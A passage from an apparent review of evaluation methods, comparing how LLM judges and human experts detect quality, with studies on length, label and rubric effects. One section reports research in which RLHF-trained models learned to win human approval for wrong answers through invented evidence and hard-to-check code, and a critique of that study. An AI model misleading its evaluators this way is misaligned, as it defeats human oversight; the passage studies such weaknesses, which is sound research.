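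No judge did well on every test. The judges were least stable when they scored school essays from 1 to 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score to only 40% of paraphrased essays, but an exact match is a demanding standard on such a scale. Across the essay tests, Gemini's scores correlated at 0.935 with the expected ones and were off by 0.34 points on average.

*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges. Other language models wrote the damaging and harmless edits, and a separate model checked them. The judges marked answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, as right or wrong, and scored MT-Bench conversations from 1 to 10. The results are given as ranges because two different models wrote the edits.

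| Judge | Accuracy on original GSM8K answers | Damage noticed, GSM8K | Damage noticed, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by harmless edits, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96–97% | 41–55% | 63–65% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% | 49–68% | 65–69% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90–91% | 9–10% | 47–53% | 2–3% |

The first two columns differ widely. Gemma marked about nine in ten of the original maths answers correctly but missed about nine in ten of the damaged ones. This may be because a judge can check a final number by solving the problem itself, while some of the damage may have changed the reasoning but not that number. If so, accuracy on the original answers would be weak evidence that the judge reads the working. Some of the damage may also have been too slight to justify failing an answer. Using a different model to write the edits changed the detection rates by 7.5 percentage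 points on average.

On MT-Bench, Gemma reacted least to both damage and harmless edits, while DeepSeek reacted most to both. Part of the difference may therefore come from how readily each judge changes its score. The maths results are more informative because DeepSeek detected more damage than Gemma and was also less likely to change its verdict after a harmless edit.

On MT-Bench, DeepSeek detected none of the damage that broke formatting instructions, though it often detected when an answer failed to meet a new requirement. Usami and colleagues found a similarly weak result for precise instructions with a different model. Changing the order of the criteria in DeepSeek's rubric altered 15.9% of its verdicts, compared with 4.0% when it judged the same items again without any change. In one case, the average score fell from 9.5 to 2.0.

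### Damaging good prose

The amount of damage is harder to establish with literary prose. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) took passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell, and rewrote each in six ways. One version replaced unusual words with common ones, such as "spiteful" with "mean". Four others flattened the rhythm, removed the imagery, made the voice generic or broke up the sentences, and the sixth made all five changes. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored every version in five separate runs.

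| Change | Average fall in score (points out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.4 |
| Less imagery | 0.6 |
| Flatter rhythm | 2.0 |
| Generic voice | 2.3 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.8 |
| All changes together | 5.6 |

In a related test, scores for the same text had an average standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs. The vocabulary effect is therefore not much larger than the noise in a single score, while the effect of simplifying the structure is about eight times as large. Vocabulary also had the least effect on scores from a second model, Qwen QwQ. Yet DeepSeek's written reasoning often included praise for the word choice in good passages, so a judge's explanation doesn't reliably show what affects its score.

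The averages hide large differences between authors. Making the voice generic lowered the score of the Woolf passage by 5.7 points and that of the Orwell passage by only 0.4. That difference may be reasonable, since simpler words may hardly harm some passages. But Moëll had no human ratings to compare with the model's, so the experiment shows what changes DeepSeek's scores but not whether they change by the right amount.

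Another problem is that DeepSeek can recognize famous writing. In a separate set of 30 texts, it named the author or work for four of the five literary passages. It may have given famous passages higher scores because it recognized them, or kept their scores somewhat higher after the wording changed. Recognition can't explain everything, because the scores fell sharply when all the changes were made at once.

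### Reversing the rubric

Another way to test a judge is to keep the answer the same and reverse the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) did this with HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. Qwen2.5 7B judged whether an answer met a criterion, and then whether it met a version with the opposite meaning.

The judge's verdict flipped in 16.8% of cases when the answers came from Google's Gemma model and in 32.2% when they came from Meta's Llama. A judge that tossed a coin would flip half the time, so noise alone can't explain these results. Something that stayed the same, such as the answer, the topic or a general tendency to pass or fail, must have strongly influenced the verdict.

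Some of the judge's unchanged verdicts could be correct, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its reverse. Suppose the original criterion is that the answer recommends seeing a doctor, and the reversed one is that it advises against seeing a doctor. An answer that doesn't mention doctors fails both. Bagaria and colleagues are therefore too strict when they argue that the judge should always have changed its verdict, but the results don't show how many of the unchanged verdicts were correct.

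Reversing the answer avoids this problem, because one version should pass and the other should fail. Another model wrote answers meant to satisfy or violate the same criterion, and the judge's verdict reversed as expected in only 37.7% of 493 such pairs. The model that wrote the answers was small, so some may not have turned out as intended, but a great many pairs would have to be faulty to explain a result this low.

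The researchers also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criteria, without the answers, and it did better than chance. This is weaker evidence by itself, since even a perfect judge would fail more answers on criteria that are harder to satisfy. All of these results concern one small judge from 2024, so they don't establish how common the failure is, but it is worth testing for in newer judges.

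### What newer models score

The strongest models do far better on questions with checkable answers. Norman and colleagues tested judges released up to March 2026 on JudgeBench, MT-Bench and RewardBench, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one.

| Judge | Released | JudgeBench | RewardBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 96.4% | 95.6% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 95.6% | 94.3% | 84.8% |
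| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 81.2% | 94.0% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 83.8% | 93.2% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 66.7% | 88.3% | 83.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 64.5% | 82.9% | 81.0% |

If JudgeBench were a simple forced-choice test with equally hard pairs, GPT-4o's score would imply a d' of 0.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's a d' of 2.5. On MT-Bench, where human votes are the standard, the same two judges are less than two percentage points apart. Those votes may reflect taste or surface features, or contain errors that no judge could predict. An MT-Bench score in the low 80s is therefore little help in choosing a judge, since judges that differ greatly in their ability to recognise a correct answer can score almost the same.

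A good score on one benchmark doesn't reliably carry over to another. GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on RewardBench but slightly worse on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench but near the bottom on JudgeBench.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which are newer still. On 400 pairs from RewardBench 2, these models were right 92% of the time on average, compared with 66% for five small open models. But on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of preference judgements about safety, they averaged 71%, only six points above the small models.

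The three strong judges often disagreed with the PKU-SafeRLHF labels on the same pairs. The judges may be making the same mistakes, or some of the labels may be wrong. We can't tell which from the benchmark score. As judges improve, wrong labels will account for a growing share of their apparent errors.

A judge can also have respectable accuracy while doing little better than always giving the same verdict. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and had people compare them on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The best of 12 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human verdicts 68.8% of the time. Always giving the most common verdict would score 66.0%, slightly better than GPT-5's 65.6%.

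The safety result makes the judges look worse than they are, because people called 94.6% of the comparisons ties. A judge that always answered "tie" would match them that often without reading the answers. On macro-F1, which gives equal weight to each kind of verdict, Gemini scored 49.4%, while always answering "tie" scored 28.3%. Gemini clearly detected some differences, but it was far from reproducing people's preferences. Most of the judges in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so the results probably understate what newer models can do.

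Benchmarks may also use larger differences than judges encounter in practice, where developers often compare models of similar strength. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that differences between ten leading models accounted for 1.9% of the variation in scores on one set of prompts, 2.8% on MT-Bench, and 15.7% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark designed to separate strong models. At 1.9%, two models that are one standard deviation apart in quality differ by only about 0.14 standard deviations of the individual scores. Comparing both models on the same prompts removes some of the other variation, but a judge still has to detect a small average difference.

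### Judging creative writing

Quality is harder to judge once obvious faults are gone. For *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built WritingPreferenceBench from 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. They removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt, and avoided pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators then scored the remaining texts for creativity, style and emotional effect.

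Fourteen LLM judges chose the text that the annotators preferred 53.9% of the time on average. The researchers describe this as statistically indistinguishable from chance, but the judges differed widely. The best, Doubao-1.5-Pro, agreed with the annotators on 68.7% of the 1,200 English pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 65.7%. With that many pairs, random guessing would rarely score above 53%.

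Some judges scored below chance. OpenAI's o3, for example, agreed with the annotators on only 42.0% of the 600 Chinese pairs, about four standard errors below 50%. If its verdicts were all readable, it must have responded to some real difference between the texts and more often preferred the text the annotators rejected. A judge can therefore score low on a forced-choice test because it applies a different standard from the annotators or because it can't tell the samples apart.

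Results also varied by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80.0% of the English poetry pairs and 34.8% of the English script pairs, and 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50% on the scripts. There were probably few script pairs, because nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/23, so a few unusual pairs could have misled most of the judges.

RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a small model trained to reason about which answer is better, agreed with the annotators much more often than the LLM judges did, on 81.8% of the English pairs and 73.3% of the Chinese ones. Two related models scored between 50% and 63%, so this kind of training doesn't guarantee success. But the high score suggests that the annotators' preferences contain a pattern that a model can detect, and that most of the general-purpose judges missed it or gave it too little weight.

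The labels are less certain than those for code. A pair could enter the benchmark if two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores were at least one point apart on a four-point scale. When a judge disagrees with that majority about a poem, it may have missed a difference in quality or made the same choice as the third annotator.

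## How well do people tell better AI outputs from worse ones?

Many benchmarks use human preferences as the standard for LLM judges, but people can also miss differences in quality. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving 51 practising lawyers outputs built to differ in quality.

### Lawyers and three grades of legal work

The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a collection of realistic assignments from the legal AI company Harvey. One task was to write interview questions for a new client, and another was to identify the contract provisions that a change of control would trigger. The researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to do each task at an excellent, good or intermediate level on six dimensions, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. They generated 50 versions at each level, so two lawyers rarely saw the same text.

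The researchers deliberately kept the differences in quality small. GPT-5.4 chose the excellent output over the good one 69% of the time, and the good one over the intermediate one 67% of the time. Some other ways of creating the quality levels raised such rates to as much as 90%, but the researchers did not want the comparisons to be trivial.

The lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer saw one output from each level and either compared them in pairs or scored each one against a rubric of specific points that earn or lose marks. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task and produced 1,530 comparisons and 1,539 rubric scores.

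| | Comparing pairs | Scoring with rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Approximate d' | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Average correlation of the pooled ranking with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per comparison or score | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

(For rubrics, the first row counts how often the output from the higher level got the higher score, with ties as half. The d' values are calculated from that row.)

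The rubrics did poorly mainly because outputs from different quality levels got the same points on about three quarters of the individual criteria. When excellent and good outputs were compared on each criterion, the excellent ones earned more points 13.3% of the time and fewer 11.1% of the time. A rubric that gives points for mentioning a certain clause in a memo may not measure how well the memo analyses it. Different rubrics might have done better, so the result doesn't show that comparing pairs is always better. But the eight LLM judges in the study also did better with pairs. GPT-5.4 matched the intended order 59.9% of the time with pairs and 42.7% with rubrics.

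Nobody checked that each "excellent" output was better than the one it was compared with. A model told to produce excellent work can fail to do so, so some choices that went against the intended order may have been correct.

### How weak judgments produce a strong ranking

The 66.9% and the 0.908 describe the same comparisons. The researchers calculated the first figure from individual choices. For the second, they combined all the choices on a task into a ranking of the three levels, then averaged the rank correlations across tasks. With three levels and no ties, the correlation for one task is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −0.5 or −1 if the order is worse. Random rankings would average 0.

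Combining choices reduces noise, as it does on wine panels. If each lawyer has a 66.9% chance of choosing the better of two outputs, the majority of five lawyers would be right 79% of the time, and the majority of 17 would be right 93% of the time. JudgmentBench had an average of 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task. The pooled rankings put the excellent level above the good one on 83% of tasks, the good above the intermediate on 93%, and the excellent above the intermediate on 97%. These average 91%, close to the 93% calculated for a majority of 17.

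If each judgment has only a 54.2% chance of being right, a majority of 17 independent judgments will be right about 64% of the time, and reaching 93% would take around 300. Even that many judgments might not make up for a rubric's flaws. Yang and colleagues point out that more scores only bring the average closer to what the rubric rewards, so if the rubric leaves out analytical depth, the average won't reflect it even when hundreds of lawyers do the scoring.

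Pooling comparisons doesn't remove shared errors, so a high pooled correlation is good evidence that the lawyers responded to some difference between the levels, but not that the difference was quality.

### When the better output is also the longer one

In JudgmentBench, the output from the higher quality level was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. Excellent outputs were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. A judge who always chose the longer output would have scored 99.3%, while the lawyers scored 66.9%. So the lawyers were not choosing by length alone, but length could still have influenced them.

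To test this, the researchers reversed the difference in length. They kept the excellent output and had the same model write a new version of the intermediate one that was longer than the excellent output by about the same amount as the old version had been shorter. For example, if the excellent output had 1,000 words and the old intermediate version had 500, the new version would have about 1,500. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs.

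| Comparison | Pairs | Chose excellent when it was longer | Chose excellent when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The researchers divided the original advantage into a part that reverses with length, L, and a part that doesn't, Q:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

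Half the difference between 70.3% and 43.7% gives an L of 13.3 percentage points, which leaves 7.0 for Q. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance, though this estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 94%. Under the model, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent output 57% of the time if both outputs had been equally long, which gives a d' of only 0.25.

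One possible explanation is that lawyers who spent two minutes on a comparison were biased toward longer outputs, taking length as a sign of thorough work without checking what the extra words contained. In that case, the 66.9% greatly overstates how well they can detect quality.

The other explanation is that longer legal work is often better. A memo that covers exceptions and competing interpretations needs more words than one that ignores them. An intermediate output that grew to three times its original length may have gained useful analysis, and the lawyers may have been right to prefer it. It would then be unclear which output in each reversed pair was better, so the 43.7% would not measure error.

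The calculation can't separate these explanations, because L includes anything that changed along with length. It also assumes that being longer helps the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. The size of the original length difference doesn't show which explanation is right either. Lawyers chose the higher level 64.0% of the time when the difference was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest, with slightly higher figures in between. To find out whether the longer versions had improved, someone would have to check their content independently.

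### Experience, expertise and crowd workers

The most experienced lawyers matched the intended order least often.

| Years in practice | Lawyers | Comparing pairs | Scoring with rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 3 | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| 4–7 | 14 | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| 8–11 | 15 | 67.5% | 55.5% |
| 12–15 | 7 | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| 16–19 | 3 | 63.7% | 55.0% |
| 20 or more | 7 | 55.7% | 50.6% |

(Two lawyers did not report their experience.)

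This difference doesn't show that lawyers lose the ability to recognise good work. Senior lawyers may value concise advice, and in this test a preference for shorter outputs would almost always count as an error. They may also have put less effort into the comparisons. The top group had only seven lawyers, so a few individuals could have produced much of the difference.

JudgmentBench had no lay judges, so it can't show how much legal training helps. *Compare without Despair* (Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta, 2024) tested crowd workers, but with older models and an easier kind of text. Thirty workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, compared summaries of news articles and dialogues. For each text, they saw five pairs of summaries from the same two models. On 100 news articles, they favoured the same model in all five pairs only 46% of the time.

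The 46% result is well above chance, since someone who tossed a coin for each pair would choose the same model all five times in only 6% of cases. If workers never declared a tie, they would need about an 86% chance of choosing their favoured model in each pair to reach 46%. Some of the switches may also have been correct, because the weaker model can sometimes write the better summary.

The workers were more consistent when the two models' outputs were easier to tell apart. Ghosh and colleagues measured how easy the outputs were to tell apart by comparing how similar a model's summaries were to one another with how similar they were to the other model's. When the outputs were hardest to tell apart, most sets of five choices included votes for both models. Signal detection theory would predict this, but consistency in favouring one model doesn't show that the model is better.

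These studies can't establish whether experts are more sensitive than crowd workers, because the two groups judged different outputs. Cong and colleagues' news summaries allow a closer comparison because experts and crowd workers rated the same texts. LLM judges agreed much more with the experts alone than with the whole panel. This suggests that the crowd workers' ratings were noisier or followed a different standard, but without gold labels it doesn't show which group was right. None of these studies includes a blind comparison by ordinary users of a new model and its predecessor, the kind of test a drinks company would run on a new and an old recipe.

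### Agreement on professional work

Experts may do better when they have more time. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on realistic work tasks, experts from the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took them more than an hour on average. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

If one piece of work was better in every comparison, the experts, who agreed 71% of the time, could have been right at most 85.5% of the time on average. If they were also equally accurate and made errors independently, each would have been right about 82% of the time.

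Agreement was much lower in JudgmentBench. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task made the same choice only 55.3% of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the outputs. Independent judges who each match the intended order 66.9% of the time would agree about as often (0.669² + 0.331² = 55.7%). Pooling the comparisons still recovered the intended order on most tasks.

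The extra time may explain part of the gap between the two studies, but the outputs also differed. In JudgmentBench, when lawyers compared pairs of outputs, 70.8% of the judgments that took at least the median time matched the intended order, compared with 64.9% of the faster ones. The researchers did not assign lawyers to work slowly or quickly, so more careful lawyers or easier tasks could account for the difference.

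How often experts agree also depends on what they have to decide. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, raters check specific facts, such as whether a calculated value falls within a permitted range. Human experts gave the same verdict on 99.8% of these checks. Human graders in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) instead wrote their own rubrics before scoring answers to business cases. Only 46.7% of pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other.

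These figures use different measures, so they can't be compared directly. But they suggest that much of the disagreement among experts comes from deciding what matters and how much. Breaking the work into factual checks removes most of that disagreement, but it also means that judges no longer assess overall quality. JudgmentBench's rubrics show that a list of specific criteria can miss differences between outputs.

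### Do people repeat their own choices?

People can also contradict their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two chatbot answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. Only one of the answers drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

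| First choice | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Strong preferences should be more stable, because a large difference between two impressions is less likely to reverse. The results fit this, but the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be chance. Some participants may also have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

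If all the changes were reversals, a repeat rate of 68% would mean that each choice matched the participant's long-run preference about 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). An LLM judge that always predicted each participant's long-run preference would then match only about 80% of the individual votes. Some of the disagreement between LLM judges and human votes may therefore come from noise in the votes. However, these participants chose the answer they would like to receive, which may not be the more accurate or useful one.

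In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated how similar two AI answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. The items included repeated pairs and identical ones. Each annotator saw three pairs twice, with the answers' positions reversed and at least 12 other items in between. They gave the same rating for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases and for similarity in meaning in 19 of 24. No rating changed by more than one point.

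Each annotator also saw two pairs of identical texts, as a check on attention. Across overall similarity, meaning and form, 46 of the 48 ratings were the maximum score, and the other two were one point lower. People can evidently recognise exact copies when asked to judge similarity. But this test differs from the ones Usami and colleagues gave to LLM judges and Goldstein gave to wine drinkers, because nobody asked the annotators which answer was better.

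The annotators agreed much less about meaning than about form, which covers features such as layout and sentence structure. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.33 for meaning and 0.61 for form. Yet when individuals rated the same items twice, they were at least as consistent about meaning as about form. Qiu and colleagues collected the repeat ratings within the same session, so memory may have made them more consistent, but the pattern suggests that people differ in what they think makes two answers mean the same thing.

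### Wrong answers that people approve

Judges of finished work may also face a model that has learned to satisfy judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested how this affects human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that score well on a reward designed to imitate human judgments.

The researchers used two small models, one to answer reading questions and one to write programs. For the reading task, 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was correct. They could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), too long to read carefully in that time. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to check each program and could run their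 own tests. Readers without a time limit determined the correct answers for the reading task, and a full set of software tests determined which programs were correct.

| Task and training reward | False approvals before training | False approvals after | All verdicts wrong before | All verdicts wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
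| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

False approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last. The researchers calculated these rates on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase.

The other results suggest that leniency alone does not explain the rise in false approvals. In programming, approvals rose by 14.3 percentage points and wrong verdicts by 14.4, while the model's accuracy barely changed, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to faulty programs. If people had only become more lenient, they would also have approved more of the correct programs. The faulty programs had become harder to tell from the correct ones, partly because they were less readable and often passed the few tests that the students wrote.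 In the first reading condition, people were wrong more often than they would have been by guessing. The trained model supported its wrong answers with invented evidence and more consistent arguments.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the software used for the training cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the passage at all. Under these conditions, the model had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

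Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward, a newer model and full passages. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but it had not improved in the original experiment. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. The software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. In a reply in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the original researchers argue that many companies also shorten texts in training, and that withholding the passage imitates human judges who don't have time to check it.

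The criticism greatly weakens the case that ordinary training makes models misleading, at least for the reading task. It weakens the findings about human judges less. The judges had the full passage and still approved most of the trained model's wrong answers, so a persuasive wrong answer can mislead people who have only three minutes to check it.

The outputs of stronger models may be harder to judge. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that LLM judges were worse at catching errors by more capable models, whose wrong solutions tended to be well structured and internally consistent. People might have the same difficulty, though the study did not test them. JudgmentBench and GDPval had people judge stronger models, and GDPval's experts spent far longer on each comparison than Wen and colleagues' evaluators. But both studies asked which output was better and did not measure how many errors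 the experts missed.

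## How are the effects of labels, length and presentation separated from quality?

The lawyers in JudgmentBench favoured longer outputs, but nobody could tell how much of that preference was a mistake, because lengthening an output also changes its content. Source labels are easier to study because a tester can change the named source without changing the answer.

### The crossed design

Suppose a tester has 200 contract summaries written by an AI, 100 good and 100 with a planted error. A judge approves or rejects every summary three times, once with no label, once with the true label "written by an AI", and once with the false label "written by a lawyer". An LLM judge can do this in separate conversations, because it remembers nothing between them. People remember what they have read, so the tester would use a different group for each condition. These figures for two LLM judges are invented.

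| Judge | Label | Good approved | Flawed approved | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | None | 80% | 30% | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| P | AI (true) | 67% | 18% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| P | Lawyer (false) | 91% | 49% | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| Q | None | 80% | 30% | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| Q | AI (true) | 80% | 30% | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| Q | Lawyer (false) | 80% | 60% | 0.6 | −0.5 |

The effect of quality is the gap between the good and flawed columns, which is 50 percentage points for both judges without a label. To find the effect of the label, the tester averages the two columns for each label and compares the averages. Judge P approves 70% of the summaries with the lawyer label and 42.5% with the AI label. For Judge Q, the figures are 70% and 55%.

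The lawyer label makes P more lenient but leaves its sensitivity unchanged. Under the same label, Q approves twice as many flawed summaries and no more good ones, so its d' falls from 1.4 to 0.6. The tester needs d' to tell these two effects apart, because P's approval gap between good and flawed summaries also shrinks, from 50 points to 42, even though only its threshold has moved. With 100 summaries of each kind, the drop in Q's d' has a standard error of about 0.3, so the tester could easily miss a much smaller loss of sensitivity.

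An AI wrote every summary in this example, so the AI label is always true. If the tester added good and flawed summaries by lawyers, each label would be true half the time, and the tester could separate the effect of the label from the effect of who actually wrote the summary.

Many experiments do not include outputs at two levels of quality. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 biases in LLM judges and measures most of them by how often a verdict stayed the same after a change, such as replacing a well-known model's name with an alias. As in the experiments that served one wine at several prices, a changed verdict shows that the label had an effect, but not whether it made the judge less sensitive to quality.

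### Text labelled as human or AI

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) came closest to the full design in *Label Over Logic?*. They had 505 people in the US rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, using a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice because it is traditional. Each person saw either the same label on every comment or no label.

| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
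|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Sound comments averaged 3.84, with similar ratings under every label. The gap between sound and fallacious comments was about 1.4 points without a label, but only about 0.5 when people believed a human was the main author. These people resemble judge Q. If the label had only made them more generous, they should have rated the sound comments higher too, since the scale left room for that. They also finished about three minutes sooner than the others, which suggests they read less carefully.

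People had written all of the comments with AI assistance, so one of the two labels that made readers worse at spotting bad reasoning was accurate.

The same labels had little effect on three LLM judges. On average, GPT-5.2 rated sound comments 0.7 points higher than fallacious ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.2 points higher, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.7 points higher. All three gaps were smaller than the gap for people who saw no label. Gaps in average ratings aren't d' values, because people's and models' ratings may vary by different amounts. Still, the small effect of labels on the models doesn't show that they judged the arguments better than people did.

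Labels affected models more than people in judgments of literary style. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. They asked 556 people and 13 language models which version better matched the intended style.

| Labels | People choosing the AI version | Models choosing the AI version |
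|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

If a human label improves the impression a text makes by a fixed amount compared with an AI label, that amount is about 0.25 units of noise for people and 0.63 for models. By the same kind of estimate, the price tag and label on Goldstein's $5 wine lowered tasters' impressions by about 0.9 units. The models' preference for the human label was about as strong when the labels said only "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. But nobody established which version of each passage was better, so the results don't show whether the labels reduced sensitivity.

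The two studies used different models, labels and tasks, so it isn't clear why the models resisted labels in one and followed them in the other. Perhaps a judge relies more on the label when the text provides less evidence of quality. A model can look for a fallacy in an argument, but it may have little reason to prefer one competent imitation of a style over another.

### Famous names, filenames and prices

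The name of the model can also affect judgments. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini judge one another's blog posts under true and false names. Claude's name tended to raise scores and Gemini's to lower them. Claude's posts fell from 60% under their own name to 18% when labeled as Gemini's.

The effects were much smaller in a test of newer models. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon score four human-written texts from 0 to 10, and changed only each text's filename. Each model scored every combination of text and filename 152 times. On average, a filename that named an AI lowered scores by about 0.1 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.2 for Gemini 4 Argon, and raised them by about 0.1 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

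Some individual texts showed larger effects than these averages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename named Claude than when it named a rival, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. Changing the filename moved the extract's average score by up to 0.85 points, while Claude's averages for the best and worst of the four texts were only 1.9 points apart.

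Popov found the same pattern with 90 AI-written texts. The part of the label effect that stayed the same across texts made up about 63% of the label-related variance for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, but only 18% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Subtracting a constant, which would correct a generous wine judge's scores, would therefore remove little of Claude's bias, whereas hiding the filename would remove all of it.

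Some labels make a claim about quality instead of naming a source. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), four LLM judges scored strategies for defending a computer network. When a poor strategy was labeled "optimal defender" and the best one was labeled just "defender", the poor strategy sometimes scored as high as the best one or higher. Because the best strategy was known, these scores count as errors.

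There is little evidence on price itself. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026), 117 people rated responses from four unnamed models and bid for access to the models. Their bids were not significantly related to how attractive they found the writing. But the experiment measured price as an outcome, so it doesn't show whether people would think better of an answer from an expensive model.

The nearest evidence comes from *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), which offered people a choice between a model with five stars for performance and one with three stars but better energy efficiency. Both were GPT-4o mini. The 105 people who chose the five-star model gave it a median quality rating of 5.33, compared with 5.00 from the 68 who chose the three-star one. The difference could be a placebo effect, but people who accept a weaker model to save energy may also rate things differently.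 The researchers would have had to assign the models at random to rule that out. A direct test would show people the same answer at different prices, as Plassmann and colleagues did with wine.

### An advertisement with and without its label

A verdict that changes with the label isn't always an error. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) placed an advertisement before, early in, late in or after a chatbot's answer. People compared the versions in pairs, once with the advertisement marked "Sponsored" and once with it unmarked. The study collected 18,576 judgments across 258 conversations, with separate questions about qualities such as helpfulness and trustworthiness.

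The researchers turned the overall preferences into scores that add up to 1 across the four positions. The late position scored 0.352 without the label and 0.252 with it, while the end scored 0.281 without the label and 0.364 with it. These scores imply that, if ties are left out, people would choose the late position over the end 56% of the time without the label and 41% of the time with it.

The versions were equal in quality and differed in where the advertisement appeared, so neither preference is a mistake. An unmarked advertisement may read like part of the answer, while a marked one interrupts it. A company that has to disclose its advertisements would get misleading results if it hid the label from its judges.

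Seven of eight LLM judges missed this change and favoured the end position whether or not the advertisement carried a label. In this case, a judge that ignored the label failed to reproduce something that mattered to people.

### Longer accounts of checking

An AI system often explains how it checked its answer. This explanation might make a judge too trusting, or give the judge more to doubt. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* with five LLM overseers, which are judges that accept or reject another model's work.

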